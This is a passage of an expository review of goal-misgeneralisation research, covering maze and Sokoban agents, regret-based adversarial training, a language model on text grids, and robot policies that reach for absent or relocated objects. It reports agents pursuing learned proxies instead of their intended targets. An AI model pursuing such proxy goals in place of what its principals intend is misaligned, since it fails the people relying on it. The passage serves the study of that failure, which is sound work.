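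In another reply, the team gave a more specific reason for speaking of motivation. Different cheese-tracking channels seem to encourage the mouse to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. For instance, editing channel 55 and editing channel 88 have very similar effects, but editing channel 42 affects the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. A channel that contributes to a particular kind of pursuit does more than record the cheese's position for general use.

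The experiments on the vector and the channels mostly support the reader's interpretation. The cheese vector transfers between mazes according to the cheese's position, subtracting it usually works like hiding the cheese, and adding it does nothing. We would expect these results if the team had been editing information about location. Turner's definition is coherent, but so broad that the mouse's eyesight could count as part of its motivation.

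We cannot tell from the existing network whether a channel that marks the cheese represents only the cheese's position or something closer to a motive, because in training the cheese was always worth having and the mouse had no other use for knowing where it was. Training a mouse to fetch cheese in mazes with grey walls and avoid it in mazes with red ones could separate the two. A channel that marked the cheese in the same way in both kinds of maze would carry only its position, while one that marked it only when the walls were grey would be much closer to a motive.

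A motive also need not be confined to a few channels. Brown and Young predict which objects their maze agents will prefer by simulating how a small number of hidden variables change during training. The predictions are accurate, so the agents' preferences have a simple structure, but the variables summarise behaviour and cannot be used to locate the motive in the network.

### Plans inside Sokoban agents

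Researchers have more clearly separated information about targets from plans to reach them in agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The networks in these studies have a memory, unlike the mouse's network, and run several rounds of calculation before each move.

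Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used linear probes to look for plans. A linear probe is a simple formula, fitted to many examples, that predicts a particular fact from a network's activations. For each square of a Sokoban level, the probes predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, the predictions traced connected routes from boxes to targets. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports that probes on language models can also recover the rough positions of the agent and goal.

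A successful probe does not prove that the network uses the information. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that most of its probes predicted well, but only the probe for box directions strongly affected the agent's moves when the researchers used it to edit the activations. For the same reason, the swap test and the steering experiments are better evidence that the network uses its cheese-tracking channels than the pictures of channel 55 are.

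Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route, then edited the agent's activations so that its plan followed the long one. When they edited the final layer, the agent walked the long route in 98.8% of trials and pushed a box along it in 80.6%. With random edits of similar size, the figures were 27.8% and 4.1%. The agent also formed plans in levels unlike those it was trained on, including some with extra boxes and targets and some where the agent itself was missing.

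Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that single channels hold the plan, so probes were unnecessary. If the channel for "right" is strongly active at a square, the agent will push a box to the right when the box gets there. They call these path channels and count 59 of them, along with 37 other channels. Wiping the path channels' memory of earlier steps lowered the share of levels the agent solved by 57.6%, while wiping the other channels' memory lowered it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also wiped 37 path channels picked at random, which lowered the share by 41.3%.

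The researchers could also see how the network builds a plan. Some filters respond to boxes and start paths leading away from them, while others respond to targets and start paths backwards towards the boxes. Further filters extend both paths a few squares at a time until they meet, and signals from walls and targets stop them from going too far. If two routes compete, the more active one suppresses the other. A separate group of eight channels mostly records where the targets are. The network therefore holds a target's position and the plan to reach it largely in different places, which nobody has yet shown in the mouse.

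Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the agent has a learned goal that differs slightly from its reward. The reward included a penalty of 0.1 for every step, so shorter solutions earned more, but the path channels do not record how long a path is. The agent usually takes the shorter route only because a shorter path is quicker to connect, and the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two routes. They describe the activations in the path channels as similar to estimates of value, which is a weaker claim than saying that the network calculates how good each plan is. Behaviour alone would hardly have revealed this difference between goal and reward, since an agent that took the penalty for each step into account would usually make the same moves.

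If researchers deleted the targets from this agent's environment, the backward paths would have nowhere to start, and the forward paths would lack one of the signals that normally stop them. If the agent still pushed its boxes along definite routes, researchers could read from the path channels where those routes led before the agent moved.

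## What kind of training leaves behaviour that outlasts the target?

Agents tend to keep a habit that training seldom penalised. One remedy is to vary where the target appears during training. Langosco and colleagues tried this in CoinRun and the maze in 2022, and it worked far better in one than in the other.

In one set of CoinRun experiments, each agent trained with the coin at a random spot in a different share of the levels and at the far end in the rest. Random placement in 2% of levels made the agents much less likely to run past a moved coin, and higher shares helped further. The experiments usually used 100,000 training levels, so 2% is about 2,000 levels.

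In the maze, Langosco and colleagues varied the top-right region where the cheese could lie, from a single square to 16 by 16 squares. The larger the region, the better the mouse did in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but it still used location as a guide until the region was quite large. They were somewhat surprised that the mouse kept heading for the corner after that location had become an imperfect guide.

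The difference probably lies in how much reward the agent loses by following its habit in the exceptions. An agent that runs past a coin loses the whole reward for that level. But if the cheese is always within five squares of the top-right corner, a mouse that heads for the corner until the cheese is close loses almost nothing. The cheese may not be exactly in the corner in most of its training mazes, yet hardly any of them penalise heading there first. Spreading the 25 possible cheese positions over the whole maze would penalise that habit much more often.

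### Why an easier proxy can win

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy when it is easier to learn than the target. A proxy may be easier because it depends on simpler features or ones the network picks up readily, or because the agent encounters it more often than the reward itself, as with the keys in the game with chests. They compare this with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. People eat many thousands of meals for every child they have, so they have far more occasions to learn from food than from having children.

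Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied how easy a proxy was to detect. Their mouse receives its maze as a stack of grids, one each for the walls, the mouse and the cheese. They added a dish, which shared a square with the cheese in most training mazes, and rewarded the mouse only for reaching the cheese. When a single grid showed the dish, ordinary training taught the mouse to prefer the cheese fairly reliably, even if few training mazes put the two in different squares. When several identical grids showed the dish and the reward stayed the same, ordinary training much more often produced mice that sought the dish.

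Ease of learning may also determine what an agent learns first. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) present a theory predicting that training moves from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret, where regret is the return an agent loses by not following the best possible policy. They saw this happen in stages in a gridworld, with regret dropping sharply as the policy's complexity rose.

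If "go to the corner" is simpler than "find the cheese and go to it", a mouse may learn the corner rule first. It then needs enough mazes where the cheese is not in the corner to learn to find the cheese. The dish experiments are consistent with this. When one training maze in a thousand separated the cheese from the dish, mice under ordinary training gradually stopped following the dish, but only after the usual 200 million steps. When such mazes were rarer, Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended training to 1.5 billion steps and saw diminishing returns.

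### Choosing mazes that expose the proxy

Training for longer is a slow way to give an agent more exceptions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead used an adversary, a program that looks for mazes in which the mouse is doing badly compared with how well it could do, and trains it on those. For a policy $\pi$ in a maze $\theta$, the regret is

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta),$$

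where $V$ is the expected return. Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of mazes. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret in any maze is as small as possible.

Suppose the cheese is worth 1 point and lies ten steps away, and the mouse goes to the corner and stays there. With a discount of 0.999 per step, the best possible return is about 0.991. The mouse gets 0, so its regret is about 0.991. When such mazes are rare, this failure barely lowers the mouse's average return, so ordinary training may not correct it. An adversary that selects for high regret would choose these mazes and make them a much larger part of training.

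In theory, this solves the problem. The mouse sees the whole maze, so a single policy could be the best one in every maze, with zero regret. A policy within ε of the minimax optimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in any maze, and its average return is within ε of the best possible in any mix of mazes. This guarantee holds however rare the exceptions were in the original mix, provided that the adversary can reach them and the reward is correct when it does. If the agent cannot see which level it is in, there may be no policy that is best in all levels, and the guarantee weakens.

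Real adversaries have to search for these mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two such adversaries. The simpler one samples mazes from the original mix, estimates the mouse's regret in each, and keeps the 4,096 with the highest estimates for training. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the mazes in its stock and keeps the results if their regret is high. In the main experiments these edits could move walls or the mouse's starting square but not the cheese, so ACCEL could make more exceptions by editing those it had already found, but not by editing ordinary mazes.

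Both adversaries need a value for the best possible return in a maze. In practice, they can use the highest return the mouse has ever achieved there. For comparison, the researchers also gave them the exact value, which a path-finding program calculated.

Their "cheese in the corner" game is a simplified version of the maze in Langosco and colleagues' experiments. It has 13-by-13 mazes with randomly placed walls, and the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. The researchers varied the share of training mazes that had cheese at a random spot from one in 100,000 to one in ten, then tested the mice with cheese at random spots.

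Ordinary training produced corner-seekers until about 10% of the mazes had randomly placed cheese. With either adversary and either way of estimating regret, 1% was enough to prevent this. The mice that failed under ordinary training were still skilled, since they did well in mazes with cheese in the corner and reached the corner efficiently when the cheese was elsewhere. In the dish game, ordinary training needed about 1%. ACCEL with exact regret worked in all the games at every share above zero, down to one maze in 100,000.

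Randomly placing the coin in 2% of training levels was enough in CoinRun, but that result and the 10% figure don't establish a general threshold. The share needed depends on the game and on how easily the agent can detect the proxy.

### What the adversaries missed

When the exceptions were very rare, the weaker adversaries seldom found any, and the mice went back to following the proxy. If there are no exceptions, an adversary that only samples and copies cannot produce one. ACCEL succeeded even without exceptions when the researchers let its edits move the cheese. But someone must first realise that the cheese's position could vary, and a designer who has overlooked the proxy may overlook that too.

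Some otherwise successful mice also did badly when the cheese was in certain positions. The researchers found this by keeping one wall layout and putting the cheese in each of 122 positions in turn. A mouse can therefore have a high average score in a relocation test and still follow its old habit when the cheese is in particular places.

The hardest case was a version of the keys-and-chests game in which most training levels had three keys and ten chests, and the rest had ten keys and three chests. Because chests are scarce in the rarer levels, the agent seldom achieves a high return there by chance. The best recorded return is then too low, so the agent's regret looks small and the adversary passes over the levels that matter. ACCEL did worse than ordinary training with this estimate of regret, but did well with the exact value.

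Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried having the adversary pick the mazes with the lowest scores, which avoids estimating regret. The adversary filled its stock with mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. These made up about 80% of the stock in most runs, compared with about 18% of ordinary mazes with cheese in the corner. The mice learned very little from them and did badly even in the usual mazes. A regret-based adversary quickly discards such mazes, because no policy could have done better in them.

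For the same reason, minimax regret does not determine what a mouse does in a maze without cheese, where every policy has zero regret. A mouse that fetches cheese from any square, and walks to the corner when there is none, still satisfies the theorem. The method penalises passing up a target, but what the mouse does when there is no target depends on what the network learned from other mazes. To change that behaviour directly, designers would have to include cheese-free mazes in training and reward something in them, such as staying still.

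### Old targets that survive new training

The tests so far remove the target after learning has stopped. Brown and Young show that an agent can also keep its preference for a target while it goes on learning to reach something else.

Their agents trained in 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a blue diamond. Reaching it earned 1 point, and every other step subtracted 0.1. Three colours and four shapes give twelve objects, and the researchers trained one agent on each for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different one of the eight red or black objects. If an agent's first target was red or black, one of its copies kept that target. This produced 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two.

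The tests added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. For an agent with a single target, only 23 of these pairs include the target. The other 253 are goal-removal tests with substitutes, because they offer two objects that the agent never trained to reach.

The agents' preferences in these pairs were orderly, as the 89.73% accuracy of the object scores showed. That figure excludes near-ties, where the rates at which an agent reached the two objects differed by less than ten percentage points. It also covers a larger group of almost 300 agents, some of which had trained with an unrewarded second object in the maze.

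Brown and Young also counted the episodes in which the agent reached neither object within 200 steps. They treated "neither" as a competitor with a score of zero, so a negative score means that the agent would usually fail to reach that object if it were the only one in the maze. Most objects had negative scores. Agents trained on more features tended to pursue more objects. The count does not distinguish agents that got stuck from agents that walked to the same corner each time, so it cannot show whether these agents had a default place to go.

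An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. To check that this preference came from the first stage, the researchers compared agents whose training differed only in whether the first target had a given feature. Features that appeared only in the first target scored much higher than they did when neither target had them.

The result was different when the two targets shared a feature. An agent that trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent that had trained on the red cross alone. It could already reach the new target by going to red things, so the second stage taught it little about the shape. The order of the two stages could therefore change the agent's preferences considerably, though it made little difference when the targets had nothing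 in common.

Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". If a rat has already learned to expect food after a light, it learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young's model, which they call latent policy gradients, reproduces these effects without training a network. It gives each agent ten hidden numbers, $w$, and simulates how training would change them. Let $\phi$ be the list of an object's features, with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for the rest. The object's value is

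$$v = \phi \cdot S w,$$

where the matrix $S$ records how strongly the network responds to each feature and how much it confuses one with another. If the object is alone in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability

$$p = \frac{e^{v}}{1 + e^{v}}.$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for reaching nothing. With two objects, the denominator becomes $1 + e^{v_a} + e^{v_b}$.

In each simulated stage of training, the model adjusts $w$ to increase

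$$J = p + \tau h(p), \qquad h(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p).$$

The first term rewards reaching the target, and the second rewards uncertainty, which keeps $p$ below 1. The objective is highest when the target's value is $1/\tau$, which is 1.43 for the fitted $\tau$ of 0.698. At that value, the agent reaches the target 81% of the time.

Training on a target also changes the value of every other object. If the target's current value is $v_g$, training to completion changes the value of an object with features $\phi'$ by

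$$\Delta v' = \frac{\phi' \cdot SS^{\top}\phi_g}{\phi_g \cdot SS^{\top}\phi_g}\left(\frac{1}{\tau} - v_g\right).$$

The fraction measures how similar the two objects are to the network. The bracketed term is how far the target's value still has to rise. If the agent already goes to the target, this term is small, so training changes little.

The table shows the results of applying this formula to Brown and Young's fitted similarities. Every value starts at zero in this calculation, although values start slightly lower in the fitted model. An object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape.

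| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | −0.08 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | −0.10 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

After training on the blue diamond and then the red cross, the agent's value for the blue diamond is 1.30, slightly below the 1.43 measured after the first stage. In a maze with both objects, the model predicts that the agent reaches the red cross first 47% of the time, the blue diamond first 41% of the time, and neither 11% of the time. In the two sequences that share red, the value of crosses is more than twice as high when the cross came first.

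The formula also suggests why the old preference lasts. The blue diamond is absent from the second stage, so the agent loses no reward by preferring it, and the diamond's value changes only because it slightly resembles the red cross. When an unrewarded object is present in training, the model has an extra term that lowers the value of that object's features. Leaving the old target in the maze without a reward should therefore weaken the preference more than removing the target does.

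### How good are the predictions?

The researchers fitted one model with 57 parameters to 298 agents, whose networks have 4.8 million weights each. The model correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in 87.71% of cases, again excluding near-ties. Accuracy fell to 79.03% when they removed the "neither" episodes and compared only the two objects, so part of the model's success comes from predicting how often an agent reaches either object.

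The model also does well on a stricter measure, the average mismatch between the predicted and observed probabilities of all three outcomes. Its mismatch was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for a guess that gives each outcome a probability of one third. No model that adds up feature values could get below 0.125, so this one achieves about 89% of the improvement possible over that guess. It also predicted the behaviour of agents trained in two stages, although the researchers had fitted it only to agents trained in one.

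A version of the model without the first stage predicted only 77.28% of preferences correctly, which is good evidence that the early target matters. A version that included both stages but not their order predicted 87.10% correctly, almost as many as the full model. The order of the stages does have an effect, but it accounts for little of the overall variation.

The model can describe only preferences between objects, so in a maze with no objects it predicts "neither" every time and can't predict where the agent goes. Brown and Young tested one kind of network, one training algorithm and one game, and trained only one agent for each training history. They argue that the many related histories make up for this. That is reasonable for averages over many agents, but a striking result from a single agent, such as the one that kept its preference for blue diamonds, could be partly luck.

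### How much depends on luck

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* gives an idea of how much luck can matter. Its researchers trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them in over 10 million episodes. Within each experiment, the agents differed only in their random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and the particular mazes it trains on.

In one experiment, 100 agents were trained to reach a yellow line on a black background. When they then had to choose between a red line and a green one, some strongly preferred red, about as many preferred green, and many had no strong preference. These preferences helped predict whether an agent would choose a yellow gem over a red line, accounting for 56% of the variation between agents.

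To look for rarer behaviour, the researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another did worse than an agent moving at random when both lines were a pure red, green or blue. If a behaviour appears in one training run out of 500, a researcher who trains 100 agents has an 82% chance of never seeing it, and most studies of goal misgeneralisation train far fewer.

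To control for accidental pickups, the study used one invisible object, which agents stepped on in about 20% of runs. The researchers also made both objects invisible, which in effect removes the goal but still lets the program record when an agent finds an object. An agent moving at random took 96 steps on average to reach an object, and a trained agent that could see its target took about four. Some agents took only 38 steps to find objects they could not see, so they must have had an efficient way of covering the maze, but the researchers do not know what it was.

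In the original version of this maze, training could have taught such a habit. Reaching the yellow line still earned the agent its reward when the shrunken picture no longer showed the line. In those mazes, the agent could do well only by moving in a way that tended to find a line it couldn't see. The researchers suggest that it may have learned a rule such as following the left-hand wall. An agent trained this way would keep searching after someone removed the line, because a maze with no line looks the same to it as one whose line is too small to see.

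## Do language-model agents and robots carry on in the same way?

Robots often carry on after the goal is removed. When researchers take away the object named in an instruction, several robot policies still reach for the place where it used to be, or pick up whatever else is on the table. A language model navigating a grid drawn in text mostly goes to its target, with some tendency to move towards keys it doesn't need.

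Training fixed the mouse's target, whereas the target of a language model or an instructed robot is whatever object or place its instruction names. Researchers can take that target away by removing the object or by changing the instruction.

The result is also easier to grade than a run in a maze without cheese. If someone asks a robot for mustard and there is only ketchup, doing nothing is better than picking up the ketchup.

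### A language model on a text grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The researchers did not train the model on these grids. At every step, the prompt contained the whole grid as rows of symbols and an instruction to reach the square marked G in as few steps as possible, and the model chose one move. All its moves were on a shortest route in grids without inner walls, compared with two-thirds in the most maze-like grids.

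One test checked for a preference for certain directions or layouts by reflecting 300 grids, rotating them by 90 degrees, flipping them along the diagonal, or swapping the start with the target. None of these changes made a significant difference. The smallest p-value for success and accuracy was 0.18.

This is a kind of relocation test, but it is weak if the original grids already had targets in every direction from the starting point. A model biased towards moving right would then do better on some reflected grids and worse on others, and the differences would roughly cancel out. The perfect record in open grids is better evidence that no directional rule overrides the target.

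In the structural-change test's grids, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. The model reached the target in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

The second figure is less striking than it sounds, because only about 3% of the moves were non-optimal. Many moves towards the key would also happen by chance, since a random step on an open grid brings the agent closer to any given square about half the time. A step away from the target is especially likely to approach the key when the key is on the opposite side of the agent.

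In another test, two routes to the target were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, compared with about half expected from a model indifferent between the routes. It reached the target in 71.4% of runs, against 75.5% in identical grids without the key. With about 100 runs of each kind, that gap could easily be chance. The preference for the route with the key is more convincing, although the researchers do not report how often the model took that route when there was no key on it.

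The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on keys and chests needed keys to earn its rewards, but GPT-OSS-20B had never been rewarded for keys in these grids. The researchers suggest that the model had learned associations from its training text, such as one between keys and progress in games, and that the instruction did not always override them.

The prompt is another possible cause. Even when the grid had no door, the prompt included a passage on how keys and doors work, with an emphasised rule that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door and an example containing both. A model that gave this passage too much weight would also head for the key. Running the same grids without the passage, or with the key renamed as a meaningless token, would help separate the two explanations.

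### What the probes add

The researchers also trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations at the end of the prompt. For each square, a probe predicted whether it held a wall, open floor, the agent or the target. A small neural-network probe was right about 70% of the time. On 11-by-11 grids its accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The neural-network probe often marked several neighbouring squares as the target, but its best guess was on average less than two squares off, even in the largest grids.

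The model writes out some reasoning before it moves. The first probe's accuracy on the map fell from 75% before this reasoning to 60% after it. A second probe, which predicted the model's coming moves, got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% after it. It was better at predicting all of the first five moves from the activations before the reasoning, though it was right only 7.3% of the time (chance is about 0.1%). After the reasoning, the activations seem to hold less information about the layout and more about the next move.

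Such a map could help distinguish a wrong goal from a mistaken belief, because a model that misreads where the target is may move in the wrong direction while still aiming for the target. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map. Many of these matches could be luck, since two of the four moves in an open grid usually bring the agent closer to the target. In the most maze-like grids, where chance matches are less likely, the figure was 37%. The model's moves also fitted the true grid better than the decoded map at every grid size.

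The probes also do not establish what the model uses. The researchers copied in activations from a run in which the agent or target stood elsewhere. Copying them at a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Copying them at all layers did, but doing this for the grid's symbols is nearly the same as showing the model a different grid. In the mouse, by contrast, editing a single number often changed its course.

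The researchers never deleted the target square itself, so none of this is a goal-removal test.

### Taxi routes with forced detours

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks of the type used for language on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride was a list of symbols giving the origin, the destination, and then the turns. The networks learned to predict the next symbol and received no reward for arriving. One network learned from shortest routes, one from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and one from random walks.

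In the test, the researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left a possible route to the destination. The destination stayed the same, but the network had to reach it from an unexpected place, like a rat started from the opposite arm of a maze. The table gives the share of rides that the networks completed validly.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
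|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The network trained on efficient routes found the shortest path 97% of the time but could hardly cope when pushed off it. The third network was trained on random walks, which included far more of the situations that a detour creates.

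A failed ride does not show that the network has lost information about its destination, because these networks, unlike the mouse, have to infer their position from the turns so far. Vafa and colleagues concluded that even the random-walk network was far from having recovered the true street map.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a good map inside that network. They could identify 99.6% of intersections from its activations with at least 90% accuracy. They also found what they call a goal compass, a pattern of activity that encodes the direction of the destination. When they turned the compass north or south, the taxi went that way. When they removed it, the network still made legal turns but seldom reached distant destinations.

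The network fails on detours mainly because it loses track of the taxi's position. Repeated forced turns leave the taxi far from its destination late in the ride, which was very rare in training. The network's signal for the taxi's current position then weakens, and similar signals for other intersections interfere with it. In a harsher test, which forced the least likely legal turn 75% of the time, the network completed 63.1% of rides. Strengthening the correct position signal raised this to 71.9%.

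In 2025 Vafa and other colleagues found that networks of this type tend to group situations that allow the same next moves. The taxi network groups intersections this way, and Beckmann and colleagues argue that this helps, because if the network confuses two intersections with the same exits, its next turn is still legal.

The network trained on shortest routes also had a working goal compass, but the researchers could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections. Its performance therefore seems to have collapsed under detours because it lost skill, not because it had the wrong goal. Vafa and colleagues' test alone could not have shown this.

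### Reaching for an object that is gone

The robots in the following tests run on vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Developers usually start from a model trained on images and text, then train it to imitate demonstrations. Many measure progress on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks whose test scenes hardly differ from the training scenes.

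In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) altered these scenes. In one task, the arm had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they removed the bottle, which is a goal-removal test in the strict sense, the arm still went to the bottle's usual place and closed on nothing. When they put alphabet soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, it still fetched the salad dressing.

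These examples are illustrations without success counts, and a memorised movement could explain them as well as place-seeking could. In relocation tests, which did measure success, two policies, OpenVLA and π0, failed completely once the object had moved by more than 0.2 simulator distance units. A newer policy, π0.5, still had some success up to about 0.4 units.

*Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (Vo, Hanyu and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which a real robot arm was asked for an object that wasn't there. The researchers put one object on the table, such as ketchup, and asked for another, such as mustard. They tried every pairing of four objects 20 times. Three policies, including π0.5, often picked up the wrong object in more than 75% of runs. Vo and colleagues blame the training demonstrations, which include no examples where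 the right response is to leave the object alone.

### The same scene with a different request

Researchers can also change an instructed agent's goal by naming a different object in the same scene, leaving the old target in place. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, did this with four robot policies in simulation. The policies went for the originally named object in 86.5% to 98.3% of attempts, and for the newly named one in at most 13.0%. On a real robot, π0.5 went for the old object in 80.8% of trials and the new one in 10.8%.

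The instructions still had some effect. On LIBERO's object tasks, replacing the nouns with random ones barely lowered π0.5's success at the original task, from 98.2% to 96.6%, but substituting a random sentence lowered it to 64.9%. On the "goal" tasks, which all use the same scene, a random sentence lowered success from 98.0% to 11.7%. So instructions matter more in general than the salad-dressing example suggests, though a policy can do without them when the scene alone indicates the task.

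Jiang and colleagues also trained probes that identified the requested object almost perfectly from the policies' activations. The activations came from the words of the instruction, which name the object, so the result shows only that the network had kept the name.

π0.5 ignored most changes of request in LIBERO but usually followed them in *InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark whose training scenes contain several plausible objects, so the robot needs the instruction to know which one to pick up. It reached the named object in 74% of 100 scenes, and when the researchers named another visible object instead, it reached that one in 72%. It probably followed the words here because the training scenes made them necessary. In LIBERO, the policy could infer the task from the scene without using the instruction, just as the navigation agent could reach the cheese in training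 by going to the corner.

But the improvement did not extend to missing objects. When the instruction named something absent from the scene, π0.5 reached for some object in 99% of runs and lifted one in 66%. With no instruction, the figures were 100% and 64%. This resembles the two-part policy, in that the robot follows the name when it matches something and otherwise grasps anyway. Zhao and colleagues conclude that language affects which object the robot chooses but does not fully control whether it starts a grasp.

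### Why the arm returns to the old place

A robot that reaches for the wrong object could be going where the scene's usual target stood, or where the requested object stood in training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, separated these explanations by keeping a scene unchanged and requesting an object that had stood elsewhere in its own training scenes. Three of six policies went to the usual target's place. The other three, π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5, responded to the request by going to the place where the requested object had stood in training.

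This is hard to reconcile with Jiang and colleagues' finding that π0.5 mostly goes to the scene's original object. The two teams may have used differently trained versions of π0.5, or the original object may often have stood where the requested object used to be.

In the relocation test, Zhang and colleagues swapped the requested object with another. Five policies almost always returned to the object's old position, while π0.5 reached the moved object in 42 of 200 runs. To find out why π0.5 sometimes succeeded, they blocked two routes by which the instruction affects the arm. The instruction can influence the movement directly, or the object's name can influence how the network processes the image, which then guides the movement.

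The count for this experiment was stricter and excluded cases where the moved object stood in another task's usual place. By that count, the intact policy succeeded in 29 of 200 runs. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to zero, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. With the direct route blocked, the policy still reached its target in 199 of 200 runs in the original scenes. The network can therefore locate the moved object, but the direct route usually sends the arm to the old place. As with the mouse, two influences compete, and ordinary tests don't reveal the conflict because both lead to the same spot.

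The team used this to correct the policy without retraining it. π0.5 generates a movement by repeatedly adjusting random numbers, and $v$ is the adjustment it predicts at each step. Let $v_g$ be the change in $v$ due to the object names' influence on the main camera's image, and $v_d$ the change due to the direct route. The corrected adjustment is

$$\tilde{v} = v + a v_g - v_d,$$

where $a$ sets how much to strengthen the first influence. Both terms are differences between two runs of the network, like the cheese vector. On a larger set of relocated objects, the correction raised the share of runs in which the arm reached the object from 22.0% to 52.6%, and completed tasks from 16.6% to 40.8%.

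### Agents that have to search

In a building, unlike on the text grid or the robots' tables, the target may be present but out of view. In *VLN-NF*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a goal-removal test from scans of real buildings. They rewrote instructions so that each named a plausible object that was not in the room, and used an image model to check that it was absent. The agent had to go to the room, search it and report "not found". Each instruction had a counterpart whose object was there, so an agent could not do well by always reporting "not found".

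The agents tended to stop too early, the opposite of the robots' error. Su and colleagues attribute this partly to imitation, because many search routes are reasonable and a demonstrated route does not show when the search is complete. Their main score runs from 0 to 100 and combines reaching the right room, deciding correctly, and searching thoroughly and efficiently. An existing navigation agent scored 4.2, two agents based on language models scored 1.0 and 1.5, and the team's own system scored 6.1. With scores this low, it is hard to tell whether the agents tend to give up or are generally unable to search.

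An agent can learn through reward to deal with disappearing targets if targets disappear during training. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026; first published in 2025) describes work at Harvard's Kempner Institute on agents that forage in a 96-by-96 grid. The agents have a memory but see only what is near them, and they must find food and water while avoiding predators. Food patches run out as the agent eats and refill slowly, and after each death the agent starts again in a new arena.

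The trained agents first explored in loops, then travelled mostly between patches they had already found. They were more likely to return to patches they had visited recently and to those that had yielded more food. The researchers could use an agent's internal activity to predict its position at least 50 to 100 steps ahead, and they take this as a sign of planning. The better the agent's current position and direction alone predict its later position, the weaker this evidence is.

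Emptying patches was part of the agent's ordinary training, so this was not a goal-removal test. An experimenter could easily make it one by permanently deleting a rich patch while the agent was elsewhere, then measuring how long the agent searched there and how often it came back. Because this agent can remember an unsuccessful visit, its search could fade as a rat's does, even with its weights frozen.

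## How far can such a test support a claim about an agent's goal?

A goal-removal test can show that an agent travels skilfully to some place when its target is missing. The test alone can't show what the agent is pursuing there, or whether "goal" is the right word, because very different rules can produce the same journey. Researchers can narrow the possibilities by varying the environment and examining the network, but every conclusion they draw this way depends on assumptions about the agent.

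### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we may credit a system with goals when doing so helps us predict what it does. "It wants to win" is a useful summary of a program that plays Go, but saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned this idea into a calculation for an object moving around a small grid.

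An object's path can be described in two ways. A device description is a table that gives the next move for each combination of the last move and whatever lies directly ahead. Under an agent description, the object usually takes a best move towards a specified place. The better description is the one that makes the observed path more probable.

Langosco and colleagues built their formal definition of goal misgeneralisation on this comparison. For a path $\tau$, they define an agent mixture and a device mixture:

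$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

$R$ ranges over possible goals and $d$ over possible devices, and each $\eta$ is a description's weight before anyone sees the path. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the unfamiliar environment and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is greater than $p_{\text{dev}}$ when averaged over its paths there.

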